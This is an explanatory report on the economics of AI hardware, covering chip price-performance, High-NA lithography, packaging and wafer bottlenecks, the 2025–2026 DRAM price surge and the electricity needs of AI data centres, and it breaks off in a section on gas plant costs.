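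The two accounts can both be right for different companies and years. It is fairly clear that the decline slowed a great deal in the 2010s, but less clear that it stopped altogether. Neither side's figures cover the past several years.

More recent plans suggest that density will rise slowly. TSMC expects its A13 process, due in 2029, to reduce chip area by 6% compared with A14, the process it refines (Mujtaba, 2026, *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029*). A13 is a minor step between larger ones, so it understates the industry's overall pace. Still, if an A13 wafer costs over 6.4% more than an A14 wafer, each transistor will cost more.

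### Dearer machines and factories

Factories print the finest patterns on a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Its newest type, High-NA, has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, so its optics collect a wider cone of light. The smallest feature a machine can print is inversely proportional to the numerical aperture, so High-NA can print features about 40% smaller in a single exposure.

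One High-NA machine costs close to $380 million, two to three times as much as an ordinary EUV machine, according to Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. Chipmakers can instead build up a fine pattern from several ordinary exposures. Cutress cites an estimate, drawn from work at IBM, that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one, which makes it more expensive than two ordinary exposures but cheaper than three. The same analysis found that High-NA would become cost-effective for most layers of a chip around 2030.

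High-NA optics also halve the area that a machine can print at once, from 858 to 429 square millimetres. Large AI chips need more than that, so the factory has to print each one in two halves and stitch the pattern together. ASML and TSMC plan to solve this with larger masks, the plates that carry the pattern, but don't expect them to be ready for production until 2033.

Adoption has been slow so far. In September 2026, ten High-NA machines were running at four customers and three more were in transit or being installed, according to Huang (2026), *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*. In July 2026, Intel became the first company to ship logic chips made with them in high volume, according to ASML (2026), *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*. But Intel uses them only for certain layers of some laptop processors,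 and has qualified ordinary EUV machines for the same layers. It has run more than a million wafers through its High-NA machines, including tests and research. Samsung plans to use High-NA for future DRAM, according to ASML (2026).

TSMC (2026) intends to start using High-NA in high-volume manufacturing in 2030. The technology works, but TSMC, its largest potential user, has decided that it isn't yet worth the cost. Even A13, a process aimed mainly at AI chips, will use ordinary EUV machines, according to Techzine's *TSMC* (2026). Since TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, High-NA is unlikely to do much for AI before 2030.

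Factories are getting more expensive too. According to Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. TSMC will spend a record $60–64 billion on new plant and equipment in 2026, and 张 reports that analysts expect $75–90 billion in 2027. These totals don't show the cost of a single factory, because TSMC is also building more of them than ever, with nearly 25 projects under way. A more expensive factory raises the cost per transistor only if its cost rises faster than the number of transistors it produces.

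### AI computing per dollar

Price-performance is the computing performance that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. In August 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the price-performance of AI chips rose about 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%) from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount that buyers paid for them:

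performance per dollar = Σ(performance × number sold) / Σ(price × number sold)

Each chip therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it. If buyers spend equal amounts on one chip that scores 1 and another that scores 3, the average is 2. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that can do twice as many 4-bit as 8-bit operations per second gets the same score at either precision.

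The table below combines Epoch AI's quarterly figures for individual chips. It gives price-performance relative to Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, at the H100's 2025 price. Blackwell is Nvidia's next generation of chips.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips (billion 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell | Average price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q4 2023 | 15.5 | 0% | 0.90 |
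| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, average price-performance rose only about 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Individual chips improved much less after their release. The H100's price-performance rose only 25% in nearly three years, as Nvidia's price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation lowered it further in real terms. Almost all the progress came from replacing one generation with the next, so the curve rises in steps. In mid-2024, an analyst with only six quarters of data could have mistaken a gap between generations for a stall.

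The same pattern makes the 49% figure less certain than it looks. The period contains one major change of generation, and starting or ending it a year earlier would give a different rate. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, and in the final quarter the average rose by less than 3%. Epoch AI stopped at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete, so the series doesn't show what happened when Nvidia began shipping its next generation, Rubin, in 2026.

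Longer records suggest that the 49% rate was not an outlier. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain in price-performance in nine years, also about 49% a year. A broader comparison in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* shows price-performance doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. These rates come from different sets of chips and measures of performance, but none of them suggests that progress has stalled.

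Peak performance is a weak guide to how quickly a chip does real work, because processors often wait for memory or for data from other chips. Users may therefore gain more or less than the peak figures imply. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a recent year, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so peak performance understated the improvement.

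Prices are a bigger problem because they aren't all comparable. Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300, but an outside buyer would probably pay more for it. If Google's share of sales grows, average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip gets better or cheaper. This may already be happening, since Google's partner Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

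Margins also help explain how price-performance could rise so fast if the cost of a transistor was barely falling. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent $52 billion on components in 2025. Only 13–14% of that, or about $7 billion, went to logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Most of the rest went to memory. Buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year. The two totals cover slightly different companies and periods, but they imply that logic dies account for roughly 4% of what buyers pay. If every transistor doubled in cost and the designers passed on only that increase, AI chips would become about 4% more expensive.

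### Which gains can continue

Epoch AI names higher transistor density, better chip designs and lower-precision arithmetic as the most important recent advances. Packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one large chip, has also become important. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Some are much closer to their limits than others.

Gains from lower precision are the closest to running out. AI models can work with less exact numbers than most scientific software, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do per second. The usual formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, a four- to eightfold gain, or 15–23% a year over ten years. Going from 4 bits to 1 would at most quadruple the speed again, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink further. The 49% estimate doesn't depend on this gain, because its measure of performance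 cancels it out. But users who have benefited from lower precision on top of better hardware will stop getting that extra improvement.

Specialised design saves time and energy by removing circuits that AI doesn't need and adding ones that do its main calculations directly. Stanford University calls this the only known way to keep increasing performance per dollar and per watt, and reports Nvidia's claim that its optimisations have cut the energy for a computation by a factor of a thousand. Such a saving is hard to repeat, because once most of the chip does the arithmetic that models need, designers have less waste to remove, unless the models change in ways that suit a different chip.

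Transistors can keep shrinking for some years. Cutress describes a roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec in which High-NA machines are used for successive processes into the 2030s. However, each new generation improves energy use less than generations did under Dennard scaling.

Packaging has more room to grow. TSMC already makes packages five times as large as the biggest area a machine can print in one exposure, and 张 reports that it is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large. Putting pieces of silicon side by side shortens the connections between them, so moving data takes less time and energy. But a package with twice as much silicon also costs more and gives off more heat, so packaging can make a chip much more powerful without making each calculation much cheaper. Stanford University notes that joining chips on an extra layer of silicon increases the cost per transistor.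 It also gives the example of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that gives off 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling.

### How far energy use could still fall

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing needs. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k·T·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at a power of somewhat under 1,000 watts, so each operation takes several tenths of a trillionth of a joule. That is more than 100 million times the minimum for erasing a bit.

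Chipmakers can't close most of that gap. One operation erases many bits, and a transistor that switched at close to the minimum energy would make constant errors because heat would flip it at random. Wires inside the chip need energy too. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated a more practical limit by adding up the least energy that switching, wiring and leakage would require. They concluded that processors of today's basic type could become roughly 200 times as efficient as they were then. The estimate relies on uncertain assumptions about future transistors, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower.

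The same Epoch AI overview gives two conflicting rates for how quickly chips' energy efficiency is improving. One is about 40% a year, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, or 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, which works out to 32% a year. The 200-fold improvement needed to reach that limit would take 16 years at 40% and 21 years at 29%. Counting from 2023, chips would reach it between about 2039 and 2044.

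Progress could slow well before then, since the easiest savings usually come first. But this limit isn't likely to cause a stall in the next few years. Energy efficiency matters sooner because it determines how many chips a data centre can run on the electricity it has.

### Computing capacity sold

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, it doubles every nine months. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by July 2026.

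Growth fell sharply, from sixfold to 2.5-fold, but 2023 was an unusual year because ChatGPT had just created a rush for chips and AI companies were starting from a low base. The slower rate is still growth of 150% a year, which is far from a stall.

Capacity grows when buyers spend more and when each dollar buys more. In Epoch AI's price-performance data, spending tripled in 2024, from $39 billion to $120 billion, while average price-performance rose only 23%. In 2025 spending rose 63% and price-performance rose 91%. Higher spending therefore accounted for most of the growth in 2024, while better price-performance accounted for most of it in 2025. Together, the 2025 increases multiplied the capacity sold by 3.1. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives a slightly lower figure, 2.7-fold growth in newly installed computing power, but it counts chips by a different measure.

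If price-performance stopped improving, buyers would have to increase their spending much faster to keep the capacity sold growing 2.5-fold a year. When price-performance rises 49% a year, yearly spending must grow by about 68% a year. Without any improvement, it would have to grow by 150% a year, and after three years it would be nearly 16 times its starting level instead of just under five times.

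### Packaging and wafers

Even buyers with enough money have had to wait for chips. From late 2024 to early 2025, the main bottleneck was advanced packaging. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary circuit boards can't fit enough connections between them. The four big American chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output.

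TSMC relieved the shortage by expanding its packaging capacity. According to estimates that Epoch AI collected, capacity grew about fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The bottleneck then moved to memory, which nearly every AI chip needs in large amounts.

Logic wafers were less of a constraint than packaging and HBM. The four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, and phones, personal computers and other products used most of the rest. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for TSMC to build a factory. They were already the main customers for packaging and HBM, so they had almost no other buyers to outbid.

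This advantage shrinks as AI's share grows. If the designers doubled their use of wafers each year and total supply stayed the same, their share would rise from 12% to 96% in three years. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Rubin and other new chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

New factories take time to add capacity. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. It has also brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. Every such factory needs EUV machines. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to increase its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. Together, the two increases would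 raise capacity by 69%. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reports that demand will probably still exceed supply in both years, and that customers already want to place orders for 2030.

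## Computer memory: a fast decline that slowed and reversed

Once TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the main bottleneck for AI chips. For half a century, the price of DRAM had fallen faster than that of almost any other product. The decline slowed in the 2010s, and from 2025 prices rose steeply. By August 2026, memory cost as much per unit as in 2007, according to charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire reported in TechSpot (2026).

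### From tenfold in five years to tenfold in fourteen

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses two sets of historical prices, both converted to 2020 dollars. John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, collected the first, which covers 1957 to 2018. The second comes from a chart by the market research firm Objective Analysis and covers 1991 to 2019.

| Data | Yearly fall, whole period | Time to fall tenfold | Yearly fall from 2010 | Time to fall tenfold |
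|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum | 36% | 5.1 years | 15% | 14 years |
| Objective Analysis | 33% | 5.8 years | 12% | 18.5 years |

The two sets agree closely, but this is weak confirmation, because Objective Analysis may have used McCallum's data.

A price that falls 36% a year drops to about 1% of its starting level in ten years, while one that falls 15% a year drops only to about 20%. Even a 15% annual decline is faster than the long-run decline in solar module prices, so the fall in memory prices slowed in the 2010s but did not stall.

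### Why memory cells became hard to shrink

A DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to a wire. To read the bit, the chip detects a slight change in the wire's voltage. If the charge is too small, the chip can't distinguish that change from noise. The charge also leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second. A small cell therefore needs to hold nearly as much charge as a large one.

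At a given voltage, the charge depends on the capacitance:

C = ε·A/d

A is the area of the capacitor's plates, d is the thickness of the insulator between them, and ε measures how well the insulating material supports a charge. Manufacturers can make the insulator thinner, but then it leaks more. They can look for materials with a higher ε, but these often leak more too. Or they can preserve A by building the capacitor upwards, as a tall, narrow cylinder.

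The side of a cylinder has an area proportional to its width times its height. If a manufacturer halves the area of the cell, the width falls by a factor of 1.41, so the height has to rise by a factor of 1.41 to keep the side area A the same. The ratio of height to width doubles. After several such steps, the capacitor is a thin column that is hard to etch evenly and can lean against its neighbours. The transistors in a processor don't have to store a charge in this way, so they didn't have this problem.

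Fourfold increases in DRAM chip capacity used to take three to six years. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that 8-gigabit chips first appeared in 2014, and that quadrupling that capacity will take more than ten years.

A fourfold increase in ten years is about 15% a year. If a chip always cost the same to make, the cost per gigabyte would fall 13% a year, which is between the two rates in the table for the years since 2010. At the earlier pace of capacity growth, it would have fallen 21–37% a year. The match is rough, since chips have not always cost the same and the price decline slowed a few years before 2014. But slower capacity growth seems enough to explain most of the slowdown.

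Slower growth in production could have had the same effect. Lafond and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.68 for DRAM, using data in which cumulative production grew 88% a year. Under Wright's law with that exponent, prices fall 15% a year if cumulative production grows about 27% a year. Separating the two causes would require a record of how many gigabytes the industry shipped each year.

### Was the slower decade unusual?

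The error formula from the hindcasting studies gives a rough answer. On the older trend, the natural logarithm of the DRAM price fell by 0.446 a year, with yearly shocks of K = 0.383, estimated from 36 yearly changes. That trend predicts a fall of 4.46 over ten years. If the price falls by 15% a year, the logarithm falls by only 1.63, so the forecast misses by 2.83 and the actual price is 17 times the predicted one.

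The expected size of the error is

0.383 × √(10 + 10²/36) = 1.37

The miss is therefore about 2.1 standard deviations, or 2.3 with the 12% rate from Objective Analysis. McCallum's data extend only eight years past 2010, and over that period the miss is 1.9 standard deviations. If squared errors are twice as large as the formula implies, as Farmer and Lafond found in their tests, the ten-year miss falls from 2.1 to 1.5 standard deviations.

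The slower price decline is suggestive but not conclusive by itself. It also looks more striking than it should if the analyst chose 2010 as the starting point after seeing where the line bends. The physical evidence that the trend changed is better, because chips did stop gaining capacity at their old rate. A forecaster using only prices would have needed about nine years to see a deviation of two standard deviations, even with the smaller errors.

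### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

There are three kinds of memory price, and they can differ a lot. Contract prices are what large buyers agree to pay manufacturers, spot prices are for immediate delivery, and retail prices are what shops charge for finished modules. All the prices in the table below are nominal. DDR4 and DDR5 are the two most recent generations of ordinary DRAM.

| Product | Kind of price | Earlier | Later | Later price per gigabyte | Increase |
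|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 chip, 16 gigabits | Contract | $8.70 (October 2025) | $48 (September 2026) | $24 | 5.5 times |
| DDR4 chip, 8 gigabits | Contract | $2.90 (June 2016) | $25 (August 2026) | $25 | 8.6 times |
| Crucial DDR5 kit, 32 gigabytes | US retail | $90 (July 2025) | $459 (July 2026) | $14 | 5.1 times |
| Corsair DDR4 kit, 32 gigabytes | US retail | $48 (2025) | about $200 (July 2026) | $6 | 4.2 times |

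The DDR5 contract prices come from Herbst (2026), *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, and the DDR4 contract prices from Notebookcheck's *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago* (2026). The retail prices are from Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026). The $90 price for the Crucial kit was a sale price. The kit became 3.9 times as expensive when measured from its usual price of $119.

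Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends McCallum's series to the present, using the price of the cheapest new memory module on Amazon each month. These retail prices are in nominal dollars by default, but readers can switch to inflation-adjusted ones. The cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit that Tom's Hardware could find in late July 2026, also at retail, cost $379, or about $12 a gigabyte.

That is only half the contract price per gigabyte of bare DDR5 chips two months later. Shops may still have been selling modules made from chips bought more cheaply. The levels are hard to compare, but prices in every series rose about four- to sixfold in roughly a year.

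This rise is much further outside normal variation than the slow decade was. Even relative to the slower trend of 15% a year, the DDR5 contract price rose by nearly five times K, the size of a typical yearly shock. K comes from yearly figures, which may smooth out sudden jumps, but something other than ordinary variation clearly contributed to the rise.

### How AI demand caused the shortage

The shortage began with AI models' need for fast memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. The limit on speed is often memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, rather than how quickly the processor can calculate. Ma and Patterson report that Nvidia's processors became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022,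 while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

Chip designers responded by adding HBM. Nvidia's Volta chips had four stacks of it, and its Blackwell chips have eight. The maximum capacity of a stack also grew, from 8 gigabytes in Volta's generation of HBM to 48 in Blackwell's, although the stacks in Blackwell chips hold less than that. AI companies need more ordinary DRAM as well. In late 2026, cloud companies ordered extra memory for general-purpose servers to run AI agents, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), which summarises research by the Taiwanese firm TrendForce.

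HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories, and HBM needs about three times as much silicon per gigabyte, according to Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* (2026). Suppose a manufacturer has 100 wafers, each of which can yield 3 units of ordinary DRAM or 1 of HBM. With 10 wafers assigned to HBM, it makes 10 units of HBM and 270 of ordinary DRAM. If it moves another 20 wafers to HBM, HBM output triples to 30, but ordinary DRAM output falls 22%, to 210. Total output falls 14%, even though the factory processes as many wafers as before.

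Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM, and all three shifted capacity towards HBM. Micron also closed Crucial, its consumer brand. Contrary Research estimates Samsung's capacity in February 2026 at about 680,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix's at about 620,000.

Uncertainty about future demand made the market more nervous. In October 2025 a South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, without specifying whether this was per month or per year. A monthly order of that size would equal nearly 70% of the two Korean companies' capacity in early 2026, while a yearly order would equal about 6%. Contrary Research says the announcement pushed memory prices up further.

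Small shortages have large effects on memory prices. Uptime Institute's *Rising cost of traditional IT* (2026) explains that production lines cost billions of dollars and have to run at full capacity. Manufacturers therefore have little spare output to sell when demand rises, and they keep producing during a glut while prices collapse. Buyers then made the shortage worse by stocking up. Notebookcheck reports that PC makers were trying to build up more than ten weeks of inventory even though laptop sales were falling.

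A lasting fix requires more factories, which take years to build. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects the new ones to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028, according to Herbst. Manufacturers have also been cautious because earlier booms ended in gluts. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", in which producers put profit ahead of volume.

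Before the solar shortage, polysilicon makers also wanted long-term contracts before they would expand. Memory makers are now getting such contracts. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, according to Chen (2026, *Samsung*), and SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

### Higher margins or higher costs?

Almost all of the recent rise in ordinary DRAM prices must be margin, because a DDR4 chip of a kind that TrendForce has tracked since 2016 did not become several times harder to make. The industry's revenue supports this, rising 81% in the first quarter of 2026, to $97 billion, according to chippub (2026). By the third quarter it had passed $192.6 billion, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), about 3.6 times its level in the last quarter of 2025.

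These figures give a rough lower limit on margins. If production had cost as much as the industry's entire revenue at the end of 2025, about $54 billion, and output had then grown by 25% at the same cost per gigabyte, production would have cost $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would have left 65% of revenue as gross margin. The true margin was probably higher, because the industry was unlikely to be selling at cost in late 2025, when prices were already rising.

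HBM was already getting more expensive before the general shortage. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth each rose about 35% from 2023 to 2025, or 16% a year. From 2022 to 2025, DDR4's price fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. Faster memory doesn't explain HBM's price increase, because the price per unit of bandwidth rose too.

Ma and Patterson attribute the rise to manufacturing. Stacks have grown from at most 4 chips in the first generation of HBM to 16 in recent ones, and each chip is also denser and harder to make. If each chip had a 99% chance of being bonded correctly and one failure ruined the stack, 96% of 4-chip stacks would work but only 85% of 16-chip stacks. The manufacturer would have to recover the cost of the ruined stacks from sales of the working ones.

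This is a plausible reason for production costs to rise, but the evidence is only two years of prices. Demand for HBM was growing rapidly in those years, so some of the increase may reflect higher margins rather than higher costs. The prices are also uncertain because, as Stanford points out, manufacturers sell HBM only to the makers of AI processors, under confidential contracts, so outsiders rely on analysts' estimates. Ma and Patterson expect HBM and ordinary DRAM to keep diverging in the long run, despite the surge in all memory prices in 2026.

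The price gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM has narrowed for now. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 a gigabyte, compared with $24 for DDR5 under contract in September 2026. If a gigabyte of HBM needs three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of DDR5, it would have to sell for about $72 to bring in as much revenue per wafer. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to raise HBM prices or move wafers back to ordinary DRAM, and either would make AI chips more expensive or harder to get.

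### Memory's share of the cost of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates spending on components for the four big American designers' AI chips by multiplying the estimated cost of each component by the number of chips produced. Memory's share of this spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while the share for advanced packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Spending on components rose by $30 billion in 2025, from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

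The shares depend on uncertain component prices. If only the memory cost is wrong, memory's share in late 2025 was probably between 60% and 67%. If every component's cost is at the least favourable end of its range, the share could be from 54% to 73%. The corresponding range for early 2024 is 42% to 62%. These ranges overlap, but the share could have been the same in both periods only if the errors ran in opposite directions.

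If memory prices doubled and nothing else changed, AI chip components that used to cost $100 would cost $163, and memory would make up 77% of that. The effect on buyers depends on how chip designers set their prices. Components were only about 27% of what buyers paid for AI chips in 2025, because designers' margins were large. Designers who passed on just the extra cost would raise chip prices by about 17%, which would cancel roughly five months of progress at the recent 49% yearly gain in price-performance. Designers who kept the same percentage margin would raise prices by 63%, which would cancel about 15 months.

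AI data centres also need ordinary memory for their servers. Creative Strategies reports that memory rose from roughly 30% to 65–70% of a standard server's component cost in less than two years. If the cost of the other components stayed the same, memory became 4.3 to 5.4 times as expensive, and the whole server 2.0 to 2.3 times. This agrees well with the contract prices.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that DRAM and NAND flash, which keeps files when the power is off, would make up 47% of big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecast that their total capital spending would rise 50% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on memory would more than double, while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by 9%.

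That now looks too extreme. In November TrendForce lowered its forecasts for both kinds of memory, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). It now expects worldwide DRAM sales to grow 69% in 2027, to $1.15 trillion, and NAND sales 29%, to $419 billion, for combined growth of about 56%. If cloud companies' spending on memory grew at that combined rate and their total spending still rose 50%, memory's share in 2027 would be about 49%, barely higher than in 2026. It would reach 68% only if cloud companies bought a much larger part of the world's memory.

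### How long the shortage could last

Companies that sell memory expect a long shortage. Samsung said in July 2026 that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028. SK Hynix said in October that the shortage would last until 2030. The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys chips and sells memory modules, expects the worst period to last until mid-2027 and does not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. Team Group has already paid 30–50% above the contract price on the spot market because its suppliers could not deliver the full amount.

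These companies know their order books better than outsiders do. They also benefit when customers are worried enough to sign multi-year contracts, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism.

Others expect a glut. Castellano argues in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (2026) that the danger may arrive only when the new factories start up. Wang notes in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) that SK Hynix's new site at Yongin could add to supply from 2028. Chiang reports in *Sigmaintell* (2026) that the consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and thinks the market may shrink in 2029.

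Many of these forecasts are compatible, because they concern different years. A severe shortage in 2027 could easily lead to a glut in 2029, by encouraging manufacturers to build more capacity. The forecasts do conflict over 2028 to 2030, when SK Hynix still expects a shortage.

Prices were rising more slowly in late 2026. Contract prices for DRAM nearly doubled in the first quarter of the year, but TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise only 10–15% in the fourth. It forecasts rises of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% for the four quarters of 2027, which would leave prices 8–31% higher by the end of the year.

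Price rises could be slowing even if the shortage isn't easing, because long-term contracts cap the price on nearly half of purchases and makers of PCs and phones can't afford much more. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. TrendForce, by contrast, expected total shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if Han's sources are smaller customers whose share of supply is going to cloud companies.

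NAND flash shows how quickly a memory market can turn. In early October, TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter. Less than eight weeks later, it described the market as oversupplied and forecast that prices would be flat or fall 5% in the first quarter of 2027, then generally decline from the second quarter.

TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity that buyers can get from any supplier. Multi-year contracts should also steady the market. But manufacturers can move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, so a fall in AI demand would quickly add to the supply of both. A contract also protects a manufacturer only while the customer can pay, and much of the demand comes from AI companies whose spending could fall.

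DRAM will most likely stay expensive through 2027, then fall sharply in price after the new factories open, probably in 2028 or 2029. If the DDR5 contract price of October 2025 was on the slower trend, the price would need to drop 91% from its September 2026 level to rejoin that trend by the end of 2029. Such a drop is possible, since the price of polysilicon fell by nearly as much after its 2008 peak. But new factories won't make memory cells easier to shrink. Unless manufacturers find a better cell design, ordinary DRAM will probably go back to getting 12–15% cheaper a year, not the earlier 36%.

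## Electric power for AI: equipment prices and waiting times

AI companies can build a large data centre faster than they can get electricity to it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A large gas turbine ordered in late 2026 will probably not produce power until the early 2030s, and a new high-voltage line can take four to six years.

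### How much power AI needs

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. These totals are equivalent to average power use of 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 114 gigawatts in 2030.

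Data centres would use a small part of the world's electricity in 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 and forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026. That one-year increase would roughly equal the projected consumption of all data centres in 2030.

The new demand is difficult to meet because it is concentrated in a few places. The IEA estimates that 93 large AI sites now under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain's peak demand (reported in O'Sullivan 2026, *Data centers and AI*). In several major markets, the announced data centres would together need more power than the whole local system supplies at its peak.

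The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, growing 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025. But the computing capacity of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while chips' energy efficiency improves by 29–40% a year. If both rates continued, AI's electricity use would eventually grow 80–90% a year and triple in less than two years. For the IEA's central projection to hold, growth in AI computing would have to slow a great deal. The agency cites bottlenecks as a reason to doubt faster scenarios.

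Individual sites are growing faster than the total. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites improves about 43% a year, slightly faster than the estimates for chips alone.

Known plans suggest that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center will grow somewhat more slowly. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to become the largest in July, with the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. At that rate, capacity would double every 10 months instead of every seven. But developers can build a site in under two years, so a larger one could still appear before January 2028.

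EPRI, a research institute funded largely by American utilities, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest single training run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. A 1-gigawatt site that kept doubling every 10 months would reach 28 gigawatts after four years, so even the top of that range implies slower growth. A company could split a run between several sites, which would make the power easier to supply.

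### What a gas plant costs

*CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of American data centres' electricity by 2030. In a gas turbine, burning gas spins the blades directly. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, and the best ones turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

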